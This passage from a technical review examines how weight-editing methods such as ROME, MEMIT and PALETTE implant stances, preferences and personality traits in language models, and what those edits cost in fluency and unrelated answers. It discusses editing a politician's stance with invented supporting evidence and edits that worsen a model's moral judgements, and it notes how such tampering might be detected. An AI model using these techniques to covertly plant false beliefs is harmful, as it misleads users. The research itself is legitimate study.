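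Huang, Cui and colleagues report that ROME failed even on UPQA requests that contain the subject word, so a missing subject doesn't explain every failure. One such request, for a product recommendation about cycling, is "Any gear I should buy for my hobby?" To answer it, the model has to get from "cycling" to products such as helmets or lights, but the edit only made the word "cycling" more probable. Similarly, the edits in FOE changed the stance but not the evidence that a longer answer needs.

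### Adding synonyms

Huang, Cui and colleagues try to widen this narrow reach by adding clusters of related terms to their edits. Claude Sonnet 4 writes synonyms for the subject and the target. For the cyclist, the subjects include "pastime", "leisure activity" and "avocation", and the targets include "biking" and "pedaling".

Larger clusters gave better results on paraphrases and implicit questions. Most of the improvement came with the first three members, and results levelled off between three and the maximum of nine. A cluster with one member is the same as an ordinary edit and still has the problem described earlier.

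Clustering synonyms works at least partly because each synonym is another subject that can retrieve the preference, so a question about the user's pastime may now work as well as one about their hobby. But "What do I enjoy doing in my free time?" contains none of the nine synonyms. If clustering also helps with such questions, the keys for related words must overlap enough with something in the question to retrieve the new answer. Reporting results separately for questions with and without a listed synonym would show how much of the improvement comes from this overlap.

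Huang, Cui and colleagues also tested whether a preference lasts through up to ten turns of unrelated dialogue before a question to which it applies. When the preference was only in the prompt, the share of answers that showed awareness of it fell below 20% by the eighth turn. With the edited models, the share stayed high throughout.

Persistence through unrelated dialogue is an advantage of changing the weights, since an edit can't drift out of the model's attention as a sentence at the start of a conversation can. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that edited answers collapse under repeated challenge, because a challenge pushes the model to abandon the answer and unrelated dialogue doesn't.

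### Editing in hundreds of answers from one person

Real users have many preferences, so *PersonaEdit*, the study that converts survey answers into edit requests, tests what happens when one model stores 200 preferences. Huang, Chen and Yen used the answers of 30 people who took part in all 15 waves of a Pew Research Center survey of American opinion. They chose ten people whose answers the unedited model predicted well, ten whose answers it predicted poorly, and ten from the middle. They drew the edits from 300 questions that all 30 had answered and kept the other questions, more than 700 for most people, as a test.

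These are the average accuracies after 200 edits.

| Model | Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unedited | 39.65 | 41.02 |
| | ROME | 39.28 | 40.83 |
| | MEMIT | 89.67 | 64.68 |
| | AlphaEdit | 89.47 | 66.33 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 27.18 | 23.92 |
| | ROME | 28.32 | 23.68 |
| | MEMIT | 95.75 | 47.30 |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.35 | 47.83 |

ROME had practically no effect, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit stored roughly 90% or more of the answers. About half of MEMIT's gain carried over to reworded questions on Llama, and about a third did on GPT-J.

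ROME's failure looks different from the damage that many edits in a row usually cause. Fluency and general language test scores hardly changed, so the 200 edits seem to have had little effect on the model. Huang, Chen and Yen don't explain this. The settings or the code may be at fault, given that ROME stores single preferences almost perfectly in UPQA. Testing the same survey answers one at a time would show whether the number of edits caused the failure.

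MEMIT's success also contrasts with its weak results in the work on PALETTE. One relevant difference is that PALETTE repeatedly uses "I" or "me" as the subject, whereas *PersonaEdit* forbids pronouns and requires a distinctive phrase from each question, such as "local community". Distinct subjects give MEMIT distinct keys, so the edits don't compete for the same key. The tests also differ, and choosing a stored answer is easier than showing a trait in conversation.

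### What carries over to questions nobody edited?

The edits in *PersonaEdit* also improved predictions on the test questions. Accuracy on Llama rose from 33.38% to 44.67% after 200 edits, and it rose for all 30 people. Accuracy increased with the number of edits, from 38.23% after 20 to 42.63% after 120. These results apparently come from AlphaEdit.

Prompting achieved almost the same result as editing. Unedited Llama scored 44.60% when given a description of the person and three of their answers to similar questions, and the difference from editing was far from statistically significant. Editing and prompting together reached 47.00%, so each seems to contribute something the other doesn't.

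Much of the eleven-point gain on new questions could come from the model getting better at guessing anyone's answers, rather than from inferring a person's outlook from 200 of their opinions. It may have learned how people tend to answer surveys, or how to give an answer that matches one of the options. GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, scored 43.89% on the same test without any information about the person, less than a point below edited Llama.

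A second experiment supports the same conclusion. For each of ten people, Huang, Chen and Yen edited 120 answers on a single topic into the model, then tested it with other questions on that topic and questions on different topics.

| Questions | Average change | Range | People with gains | People with losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | +49.58 points | +30.83 to +61.67 | 10 | 0 |
| Same topic, not edited | +1.60 points | −11.76 to +22.58 | 3 | 4 |
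| Other topics | +3.54 points | −1.32 to +7.79 | 9 | 1 |

There is no sign here that an attitude spread from the edited questions to related ones. If the edits had taught the model what a person thinks about guns, for example, its answers to other questions about guns should have improved most. Instead, answers on the same topic improved less on average than answers on other topics, and they got worse for four of the ten people. The wide range on the same topic may be partly noise, since there were probably few such questions left to test.

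Huang, Chen and Yen, by contrast, conclude that topic labels written by people don't match how a model groups questions. They instead cluster the questions by the model's hidden vectors at the subject and choose edits from every cluster. With 20 edits, this method scored 38.23% on the test questions, compared with 37.56% for edits chosen at random. The improvement is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and too small to show that the clusters capture a person's attitudes.

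A more informative test would be to edit one person's answers into the model and measure its accuracy on another person's. If accuracy also rose by ten points for the second person, almost none of the gain would be specific to the first.

### Has the model's own opinion changed?

The results on FOE and UPQA don't show that the model's own opinions or preferences have changed, since those edits concern a politician's stance or a user's tastes. For example, a model can recommend ice cream to one user without having a preference for ice cream itself.

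The survey questions in *PersonaEdit* come closer because they ask "you" for an opinion. But Huang, Chen and Yen score only whether the model picks the respondent's option, not whether it would defend that option or let it influence advice.

*CounterMoral* comes closer still, since its prompts don't attribute the judgement to anyone else. But a model could complete the sentence about cheating with "creativity" and still call cheating wrong. And some of the edits don't reverse a judgement. One replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as the thing that funding wildlife conservation protects, and both are reasons to fund it.

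In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,001 moral scenarios from existing datasets and edited either the model's verdict on an action or the action it would choose in a dilemma. With ROME and FT-M, the edits worked well on the targeted scenarios, whether they were meant to make the model's behaviour better or worse. They also report that a single edit changed the accuracy of the model's moral answers across many other scenarios, including more ambiguous ones. In their tests, answers about justice and virtue changed most and answers based on duties changed least.

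This seems to conflict with the evidence, including the UPQA study's, that ROME edits rarely carry over to a different subject. But an edit can change the model's answers to many prompts without spreading the opinion it was meant to instill. If it makes a verdict such as "wrong" more probable everywhere, the model's answers will change even in scenarios unrelated to the edited one.

The direction and size of the change in accuracy can help distinguish a new moral outlook from a bias toward one word. Huang, Tan and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, so a model that always gave the same verdict on a two-way choice would score about 50%. If a harmful edit lowered accuracy from 80% to 50%, the model might simply have stopped distinguishing right from wrong. If accuracy fell to 20%, the model would still be distinguishing them but reversing its answers.

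## What do the edits cost in fluency, coherence and unrelated answers?

An edit does harm if it changes answers it wasn't meant to change, whether or not it has changed the model's outlook. Researchers have measured this harm for sentiment, personality and stance edits, and the results look contradictory. ROME does almost no harm by most measures, but by one measure a single edit destroys nearly all of the model's correct answers about a politician's other views. The results differ mainly because most of the tests never mention the edited subject.

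### Fluency after sentiment edits

ROME and MEMIT seem to leave a model's writing largely intact, judging by the fluency score, which falls when generated text repeats itself. Zhang and colleagues published these scores for Llama-2-7B-chat after edits to counterfactual statements and ConvSent's sentiment edits.

| Method | Fluency, facts | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 547.22 | 621.45 |
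| FT-L | 528.26 | 607.86 |
| AdaLoRA | 580.29 | 606.42 |
| ROME | 584.04 | 606.32 |
| MEMIT | 575.96 | 602.62 |
| FT-M | 575.62 | 592.52 |
| SERAC | 549.91 | 458.21 |
| MEND | 555.72 | 379.43 |

The results don't include the unedited model, so the exact loss is unknown, but two methods give a rough idea of its score. ICE, which leaves the weights alone, scored 621 on sentiment, and FT-L, which may have barely changed the model, scored 608. If the unedited model would score between these two, ROME lowered the score by at most 15 points, or about 2%.

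The two columns are harder to compare with each other because the datasets contain different questions and longer answers tend to score higher. For example, a 50-word answer with no repeated word pairs scores about 15% lower than a 100-word answer with none, even if the writing is equally good. Most methods scored higher on sentiment than on facts, but this doesn't mean that sentiment edits improve a model's writing. Short answers may also explain part of SERAC's low score.

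A high score doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense either. Shuffling the words of a good answer makes it meaningless, but the score will usually stay the same or rise because shuffling breaks up common pairs such as "of the". In another test by Zhang and colleagues, the model should answer "I don't know" to questions about private information. ICE scored 794 on this test, the highest fluency in the study, but that is hardly evidence that it produced the best prose. The score also doesn't detect contradictions. For example, the edited Mistral wrote fluently that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, then cited a bill of hers to ban assault weapons.

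The score is much better at detecting total breakdown. Gupta and colleagues used a similar entropy measure to find edits after which GPT-J could only repeat a word. ROME's average score of 606 on ConvSent makes it very unlikely that its edits often broke the model this way.

The evidence from PersonalityEdit concerns methods other than ROME and MEMIT. Mao and colleagues removed incoherent MEND answers before scoring and don't report how many, so MEND's trait scores leave out what may have been its main drawback. Both MEND and SERAC produced less fluent text on chat models than on GPT-J.

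Mao and colleagues also measured how much each method disturbed the model's opinions on other topics. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the disturbance was 0.22 for SERAC, 0.79 for MEND, 14.11 for in-context editing and 23.83 for a plain instruction. The last two methods were the least selective, but they expressed the requested trait best. A developer can also remove an instruction when the conversation moves to another topic, whereas a change to the weights remains.

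### Coherence after personality edits

PALETTE edits what a model says about "I", so its likely side effects are less obvious than repetition. For example, a reply could be varied and grammatical but barely relate to what the user said. Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B for naturalness and coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. They also tested the edited models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

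| Edited toward | Naturalness | Coherence | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.08 | 4.06 | 0.14 |
| Extraversion | 4.14 | 4.29 | 0.12 |
| Introversion | 3.99 | 4.16 | 0.13 |
| Intuition | 4.03 | 4.09 | 0.12 |
| Sensing | 4.07 | 4.13 | 0.14 |
| Feeling | 4.11 | 4.18 | 0.12 |
| Thinking | 4.14 | 4.42 | 0.12 |
| Perceiving | 3.64 | 3.78 | 0.10 |
| Judging | 4.12 | 4.05 | 0.14 |

Only the Perceiving edits clearly lowered the ratings. Hwang and colleagues conclude that PALETTE preserves the quality of replies. However, they told the judge, GPT-4o, which personality the edit was supposed to induce and asked it to apply the criteria with that personality in mind, so a reply can gain points for fitting the trait.

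This would help explain why coherence rose after six of the eight sets of edits, which is surprising after a dozen changes to a weight matrix. Thinking had the largest gain in trait score and the highest coherence, and Perceiving had the smallest gain and the lowest coherence, but the other six traits don't follow this pattern closely. The unedited model has no induced personality, so its ratings may not be comparable with those of the edited models.

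HumanEval avoids this problem because it checks whether code works. None of the edited models beat the unedited one, and six did worse. The largest drop, from 0.14 to 0.10, means about 16 solved problems instead of 23, which could easily be chance. But HumanEval is a poor test for damage from these edits. Its prompts are Python functions with short descriptions, where the word "I" seldom appears, so the model rarely computes a key like the edited ones. Everyday requests such as "I'm driving to Lyon tomorrow, how long will it take?" would be a harder test.

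Hwang and colleagues say that the decline for Perceiving also appears in Mistral-7B. They attribute it to a mismatch between the open-ended language of Perceiving types and the structured answers that models learn to give. However, the published table for Mistral repeats all 27 Qwen figures exactly. This is almost certainly a copying error, so data from only one model support the decline.

Vague target words don't seem to be the cause. The published Perceiving requests have target words such as "letting", "handling" and "tolerating", but the Judging requests have equally vague ones, such as "making" and "maintaining", and barely changed the ratings.

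### The same politician's other stances

The clearest evidence of harm to unrelated answers comes from FOE. After each edit, Cao and colleagues asked the model about another stance of the same politician and about another politician's stance on the same issue. A score near the unedited model's means the model kept its original answers. The table gives Llama's score first and Mistral's second.

| Method | Same person, other issue | Other person, same issue |
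|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.73 / 1.42 | 1.74 / 1.46 |
| ROME | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 1.14 |
| ROME with evidence | 0.29 / 0.22 | 1.46 / 1.41 |
| FT-M | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.07 / 0.16 |
| LoRA | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.59 |
| BiPO | 1.26 / 1.43 | 1.09 / 1.37 |

An answer scores 0, 1 or 2, so an average of 0.08 means at least 92% of the answers scored 0 and no longer gave the politician's recorded stance. An edit about Harris and taxes would therefore usually stop the model from giving her recorded stance on transgender rights. The scores don't show whether the model then reversed her other stances or just repeated the one about taxes.

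ROME's design makes this kind of damage likely. The edited key depends on the politician's name and the words before it, and every question in FOE about the same person begins in nearly the same way, so the matrix returns nearly the same new value whatever the issue. ROME's penalty against essence drift is meant to limit such effects, but it protects only what the model predicts after a phrase like "Kamala Harris is a".

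Other politicians have different keys, so ROME preserved their answers better. FT-M and LoRA preserved almost none of either kind of answer. Activation steering with BiPO did the least damage but mostly failed to change the target stance.

The damage seems worse than for ordinary facts, where ROME left about half of the tested answers unchanged. Possible reasons are that the FOE questions closely resemble one another and that the target is a whole sentence instead of one or two words.

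The FOE results are consistent with ConvSent, where ROME's effect on unrelated answers rounded to 0.00, because ConvSent's unrelated questions are about a different topic and so have a different subject. A ConvSent equivalent of FOE's harder test would edit the model's opinion of bananas and then ask how to ripen them.

"ROME with evidence" in the table is the procedure that gave the new stance better support. It makes an ordinary ROME edit, instructs the edited model to state its evidence, then edits again with the stance and this mostly invented evidence as one long target. It preserved more of the other answers than plain ROME did, but Llama still lost at least 71% of those about the same person. Cao and colleagues suggest that this overfitting could help people detect tampering. Someone who suspected an altered stance could ask about the politician's other positions.

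General reasoning, by contrast, barely changed. For the version with evidence, Cao and colleagues report the following accuracies on Llama, averaged over three edits:

- **Commonsense questions:** 74.7%, compared with 74.6% before editing.
- **School mathematics:** 84.0% both before and after.
- **Checking factual claims:** 58.2%, compared with 57.4% before editing.

The results on Mistral were similar. But these figures don't cover plain ROME, and three edits are far too few to reveal a rare but severe failure. If one edit in a hundred broke the model, a sample of three would include such an edit only about 3% of the time.

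The tests may also miss damage to a model's other answers on the edited issue. FT-M with evidence cut the score for other politicians on the same issue from 1.74 to 0.27, so the model evidently lost most of those answers. Yet this method also left the reasoning scores, including school mathematics, nearly unchanged.

### How one ROME edit can break a model

Some ROME edits leave the model unable to write at all. The immediate cause is that the original code mixes averaged and plain keys when it computes the update, which can bring the denominator close to zero and make the update very large.

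*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* measured the effect in GPT-2 XL, where the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for those that caused collapse. The numerator differed only by a factor of about two. These averages suggest that the harmful updates were roughly 500 times as large as the normal ones.

The study then measured each edited model's perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to ordinary text. It was 69 for unedited GPT-2 XL and as high as 26,085 after one of these edits. When the edits used averaged keys throughout, as r-ROME does, the maximum was 71.

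Nearly all the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. The first token in a text has no earlier tokens as context, and its vectors differ considerably from those of the same word later in a text. The averaged key comes from texts in which the subject appears later, so it has little in common with the plain key. Llama and Mistral models mostly avoid this problem because their tokenizers add a special marker before the first word. When the researchers removed the marker, these models collapsed too.

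This matters for personality edits because "I" is a one-word subject that often starts a sentence. Editing "I prefer solitary hobbies" into GPT-J with the original code would recreate the riskiest arrangement. PALETTE avoids this by using r-ROME and putting a question before "I". FOE's questions start with "What is", so the politician's name never comes first. But the collapse experiments all used factual edits, so the risk for "I" is an inference.

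### What accumulates over many edits

r-ROME prevents sudden collapse but not gradual damage. When Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, each to a fresh copy, the locality score was 80.6%. When they made the same edits one after another in a single model, it fell to 59.5%.

Even far fewer edits can harm a model. Lin and colleagues edited facts into LLaMA-2-7B and tracked its average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading, other languages and programming.

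| Edits made | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 32.5 | 32.8 |
| 10 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| 20 | 26.8 | 20.3 |
| 100 | 18.3 | 3.1 |

PALETTE makes 12 edits, which is more than the number at which Lin and colleagues found no loss but fewer than the number at which ROME had lost 18% of the average score. PALETTE may not cause a similar loss, because it uses a different model, layer and kind of edit. GRACE, which stores new answers outside the original weights, still scored 32.7 after 100 edits.

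Hwang and colleagues come closest to testing how trait edits accumulate. They varied the number of self-descriptions they edited in Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured the trait score.

| Trait | 0 edits | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion | 0.560 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.636 | 0.633 |
| Extraversion | 0.410 | 0.514 | 0.521 | 0.524 | 0.475 |
| Feeling | 0.635 | 0.683 | 0.691 | 0.726 | 0.709 |
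| Thinking | 0.365 | 0.515 | 0.594 | 0.620 | 0.601 |

All four scores were slightly lower after 16 edits than after 12, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to redundancy or instability. None of these declines is large enough to rule out chance. The edits may also overwrite one another. r-ROME makes the matrix return the newest value exactly, so if two statements about "I" have very similar keys, the second edit will largely replace the first.

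In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues edited Introversion and Thinking into the same model, presumably with 24 edits in total. The scores were 0.665 and 0.652, higher than for either trait edited alone, so 16 edits are probably not a hard limit. But the experiment did not measure general ability, which can decline even when trait scores stay high.

The damage builds up gradually partly because each edit pushes the matrix further from its original state. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, tracked the sum of the absolute weights in the edited matrix of GPT-2 XL. The sum grew by 317% over a series of ROME edits and by 61% with MEMIT, but by at most 0.27% during ordinary fine-tuning. Setting some columns of the update to zero brought the model's internal representations of facts closer to their original state, which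 supports the view that the size of the change contributes to the damage.

One remedy is to retrain only the few entries of the value vector that matter most for each new fact. This preserved more than 70% of general ability in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B, which is a clear improvement, but the loss could still be considerable.

The direction of the change matters too. A weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input much more than others, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links general ability to the most strongly amplified ones. Repeated edits gradually distorted these directions. The edits and general ability both held up in the early rounds, but deteriorated rapidly after round 10 until both were almost entirely lost.

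AlphaEdit is designed to prevent each update from affecting old keys. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that this guarantee would be exact only if every key to be protected were known. In practice, the editor estimates these keys from a finite sample, so each edit slightly disturbs old knowledge. BetaEdit, a 2026 method, measures how these disturbances accumulate.

Standard editing tests can miss serious damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), three of the five combinations of model and method scored no better than chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 1,000 edits. Edit success was still 100%, and locality tests showed no obvious damage.

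The same study also found a less visible loss, in the models' ability to tell reliable choices from unreliable ones. It tested this on facts that nobody had edited, by giving models a passage that contradicted an answer they remembered and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. Among the quarter of choices in which the models were most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2% after editing. A random weight change of the same size harmed this ability much less.

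All of these experiments on accumulated damage except PALETTE's used factual edits. For attitudes, there is only scattered evidence, such as the repeated edits of stereotypes and survey answers. Repeating the test with contradictory passages after stance edits would be especially useful, because a model that had become worse at weighing evidence might keep or drop a false stance for reasons that have little to do with the edit itself.

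## Can an edit tied to one subject become a general disposition?

When Cao and colleagues used ROME to change one of a politician's stances, the edited model usually stopped giving that politician's recorded stances on other issues. An edit to one fact should have left those other stances alone. An edit to a trait would need to spread much further, because a trait should show in replies about work, pets or television. ROME's formula determines how far an edit spreads.

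### How much of an edit reaches another key

ROME changes the matrix W so that the key k∗ returns the new value v∗ instead of the old one, Wk∗. Multiplying the edited matrix by any other key k gives

W′k = Wk + (v∗ − Wk∗) × g(k), where g(k) = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The vector v∗ − Wk∗ is the same for every key, so only the number g(k) differs. At the edited key, g is 1 and the output changes by the full vector. Where g is 0, the output doesn't change. A value between 0 and 1 moves it by a fraction of the vector, and a negative value moves it in the opposite direction.

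In the earlier two-dimensional example, W and C were the identity, k∗ was (1, 0) and v∗ was (0, 1), so v∗ − Wk∗ is (−1, 1). For the key (0.6, 0.8), g is 0.6, so this key receives 60% of the change even though the edit targeted only k∗. Its output becomes (0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (0, 1.4).

The covariance C usually makes this leakage smaller. If C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), g for the same key falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Any update with g equal to 1 at k∗ would store the new value exactly, and ROME's least-squares problem selects the one with the smallest average g² over ordinary text.

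That is a sensible choice for a fact. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, g should be near 1 wherever the text mentions the Space Needle and near 0 elsewhere. But a trait needs a shift in the same direction in almost every context, so the design that keeps edits local makes it hard to create a disposition. The obstacle is ROME's choice of update, since other rank-one changes can act in nearly every context.

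Edits to one subject do leak into others in real models. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) attributes interference between edits to superposition, the overlap between the representations of different pieces of knowledge. It found this overlap in every language model it examined. The overlaps averaged zero and were heavy-tailed, so most were small and a few were very large. Such leakage would change a few contexts a lot without producing the consistent shift across contexts that a trait requires.

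The study also recommends editing larger models, which suggests that they have less overlap. If so, and if PALETTE works through leakage, its effect should weaken as models grow. In tests of the 2025 version of PALETTE on three sizes of Qwen2.5, the Feeling gains shrank as the model grew, but the Thinking gains fell and then partly recovered.

### How much does a key change with the wording?

Even a factual edit has to work for more than one key, because a subject's key changes with its wording and context. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much it changes, using kᵀC⁻¹k∗, the numerator of g(k), as their measure of similarity. They derived two requirements from it. Similarity must be high enough for every way of naming the subject and low enough for everything else. Making the new value more extreme makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second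 harder, because it enlarges the shift at every key.

Llama-2-7B often violated both. For 100 facts, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten rewordings of each subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". On a scale where the original key, which should be close to g, scores 1, most rewordings scored below 0.4, and some scored no higher than a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text produced similarities from 0.2 to 0.9.

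Yan and colleagues then tested 400 edits, one at a time. The table shows the percentage of edits for which the new object was the model's top prediction.

| Method | Original prompt | Subject reworded | Subject's tokens shuffled | Long text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 89.8 |
| r-ROME | 99.7 | 58.9 | 14.7 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 73.3 | 30.0 | 92.3 |

About four in ten ROME edits failed when the subject was worded differently. The low scores for shuffled subjects matter less, because "ia Sloven" doesn't name anything and there is no reason to expect the new answer. They do show that the key depends on token order as well as on which tokens are present.

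Still, 61% is fairly high given that most of the reworded keys had a similarity below 0.4. Part of the shift was evidently enough for many facts, perhaps because ROME makes the new word much more probable than it needs to be. This is mildly encouraging for personality edits, since a weak but widespread leak might also have a visible effect.

The second requirement failed too. In about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text, Yan and colleagues found passages about other subjects with keys close to those of the edited subjects. The closest match for "Michael Jordan" was a basketball passage ending in "Kobe", and for "BMW Z3" it was a rally report ending in "Toyota Celica". An edit about Jordan could therefore affect what the model says about Kobe Bryant. A search this large will find some extreme matches, so these examples don't show how common such matches are. Both are also close in meaning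 to the edited subject, whereas a trait would have to affect unrelated topics.

Their remedy, Robust Edit Pathway, adds a small trained module that moves the keys of reworded subjects closer to the edited key. A gate controls whether the module applies to each token. ROME's success on reworded subjects rose from 61% to 88% for wordings used to train the module, and from 63% to 76% for new ones. Locality fell by only 1.5 points. But training requires examples of what counts as the same subject, and for a trait these would have to include almost every kind of sentence that a chatbot handles.

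### Is "I" an exception?

The key for "I" varies with the words before it, even though "I" seems to avoid the problem of rewording because people and chatbots use it for themselves in every conversation. In one Extraversion request from Hwang and colleagues, "I" follows a question about social gatherings and the words "At social gatherings". In a reply to someone whose dog has died, "I" would follow very different words, and its key might have little in common with the edited one.

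Many replies also never use the word "I". One example is PALETTE's published Thinking reply to the user who had a good day at work. An edit that acted only when the model referred to itself as "I" could not have changed that reply.

Something else must carry the effect to new dialogues. There are at least four possibilities, all of them conjectures.

The first is the user's own "I". The message about the good day at work begins with "I", so the edit could shift the vector there, and later layers would then use the shifted vector to produce the reply. In this case, PALETTE would be changing how the model represents the user, which is not what a self-description is supposed to do.

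The layout of the prompts is another possible explanation. In several edit requests, "I" comes directly after a label that introduces the model's answer. The test prompts end with a similar label, so the keys at the start of any reply may overlap with the edited ones, even if the reply begins with a different word.

The leak could also be much broader. Hwang and colleagues include the covariance C in their printed formula, but their published settings switch it off. If the code follows the settings, g(k) depends only on the plain overlap between k and k∗. In the two-dimensional example with correlated entries, this would raise g for (0.6, 0.8) from 0.2 back to 0.6. ROME's other safeguard, the penalty for essence drift, is probably weak here because it would rely on the ungrammatical phrase "I is a".

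Finally, small leaks from several edits can add up. Suppose 12 edits of equal strength each have a g of 0.05 at some ordinary token. If they all push in the same direction, the total shift is 60% of one full edit. If the directions are unrelated, it is only about 17%. The combined effect depends on how similar the values for words such as "factual" and "numbers" are.

Researchers could test these explanations because the edit adds a known vector at each token. For example, they could remove that vector only at the user's "I" and see whether the Thinking score returned to its original level. Removing it only at the reply's tokens would test whether the edit acts mainly while the model generates the reply.

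### Several values for one key

MEMIT worked better with reworded subjects than r-ROME did, so sensitivity to wording doesn't easily explain MEMIT's weak effect on traits. The effect is more likely weak because the keys in these edits are too similar to one another.

In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) tested what happens when many edits share a subject. They took 100 kinds of facts about people from Wikidata and wrote each as a short sentence, such as "John Smith's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama". Every sentence in one dataset was about John Smith, while the other dataset used a different name in each sentence but kept the same relations and answers.

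MEMIT stored nearly all the facts, even in a batch of 100, when each fact used a different name. When all the facts shared one name, success dropped sharply with just two facts in the batch and was below 50% with ten. The table gives the share of successful edits for batches of 100, with the repaired method, MEMIT-Merge, in the last column.

| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
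|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

Fine-tuning a single layer worked about as well with one name as with many, so the facts about John Smith were not inherently harder to learn. The problem is that MEMIT computes a separate value for each fact, but the key is the same whenever a sentence begins with "John Smith".

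A matrix can return only one vector for a given key. If two edits require v₁ and v₂ for the same key, the midpoint of v₁ and v₂ is the vector w that minimises |w − v₁|² + |w − v₂|². MEMIT also gives weight to the old value. Suppose the old value is (1, 0), the new ones are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and W and C₀ are the identity. The edited matrix then returns (⅓, 0), the average of all three. The two requested changes to the second number cancel out, and neither fact gets its requested value.

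MEMIT-Merge optimises one value for all the facts about a subject:

v = argmin Σ −log P(oⱼ | s, rⱼ)

s is the shared subject, rⱼ and oⱼ are the relation and new object of each fact, and the model computes each probability with v in place of the old value. One vector can work for several facts because the relation comes after the subject, so later layers can retrieve different answers from the same vector. A vector that produces both of two answers may exist even if the midpoint of their separately optimised values produces neither.

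MEMIT-Merge's success rate stayed above 90% at batch sizes where MEMIT's had fallen to about 50%. At 100 facts, however, MEMIT-Merge's success rate was only 51% to 71%, perhaps because one vector can't reliably hold that many unrelated answers.

This may explain why MEMIT changed personality scores so little. Most PALETTE requests have the subject "I" or "me", and Dong and colleagues' tests included the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used for PALETTE. If the 12 values partly cancel each other out, the edited model should stay close to the original, as MEMIT's small gains suggest it did. The failed edits about John Smith fit the same pattern, since they left unrelated answers almost entirely unchanged.

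The explanation remains an inference, though, and the conflict in PALETTE is probably only partial. Dong and colleagues also measured the average distance between keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B:

- 0 for one subject at the start of every sentence
- 10.5 for one subject after varying words, as in "The name of the father of John Smith"
- about 26 for different subjects, in either position

Edits succeeded less often the closer their keys were. In PALETTE, each "I" follows a different question, so the keys are unlikely to be identical. The values may also conflict less than those for John Smith's facts, because "factual", "numbers" and "logic" all suit a Thinking type. An average of their values might preserve what they have in common.

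Hwang and colleagues suggest instead that MEMIT generalises facts too rigidly, whereas people express a personality in many different ways. They don't test this explanation, and it's not obvious why rigid generalisation would leave the trait scores almost unchanged.

Checking MEMIT's answers to the 12 edited questions would help to distinguish between the two explanations. If MEMIT failed to store many of the answers, conflicting values would be a likely cause. If it stored all 12 and the replies still didn't change, the problem would be that the edits don't generalise. It would also be useful to run MEMIT-Merge on the same requests, because a single value for "I" that makes all 12 self-descriptions likely seems closer to a disposition than 12 separate values.

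Making the edits one at a time doesn't remove the conflict. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) compared sequences whose first and last edits shared a subject with sequences whose first and last edits didn't. It tested ROME, MEMIT and a MEMIT variant called PMET on three models, repeating each test 30 times. The first edit survived much less well when the last one was about the same subject.

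With r-ROME, a second edit to the same key would add v₂ − v₁ to the stored value v₁, leaving the same matrix as if only the second edit had been made. Twelve edits to the same key would therefore have the same effect as the last one alone, so PALETTE can combine its self-descriptions only to the extent that their keys differ.

### What does a one-word target specify?

Even an edit that reached every context might not produce the intended trait, because the target is usually a single word. ROME optimizes v∗ to make that word likely after the prompt, and its objective has no term for the quality or tone of the text that follows.

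In the request about emotional resonance and factual arguments, the target is "factual". A value vector that made the model more analytical could make this word likely, but so could one that favoured the second of two options or just boosted "factual". Nothing in the search favours the analytical vector. If the search finds one that just boosts the word, an edit that leaked more widely would spread a preference for that word instead of a way of thinking.

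However, an edit with a one-word target can change more than that word. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give "medicine" as the field of the physicist Pierre Curie. The edited model then wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and, in answer to a different prompt, that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The model already associated medicine with physicians and vaccines, and the edit brought these associations into its text about Curie.

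"Factual" might similarly bring in associations with evidence or a dry tone. This is less likely for "taking", the target in an Extraversion request about taking the lead at social gatherings, or for "group", from a request about group activities. The connection between these words and extraversion comes almost entirely from the question. Even a suitable word does not determine the tone or length of a reply.

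This limit is separate from the problem with keys. A better key can make the edit take effect in more conversations, but it doesn't specify what the model should write in them. A longer target can specify a whole reply, but the edit may still take effect only after one question.

### Editors for longer answers

*Everything is Editable* introduced UnKE, short for Unstructured Knowledge Editing, for facts that take a paragraph to state. It needs no subject and can use the whole paragraph as its target. An edit has two main steps:

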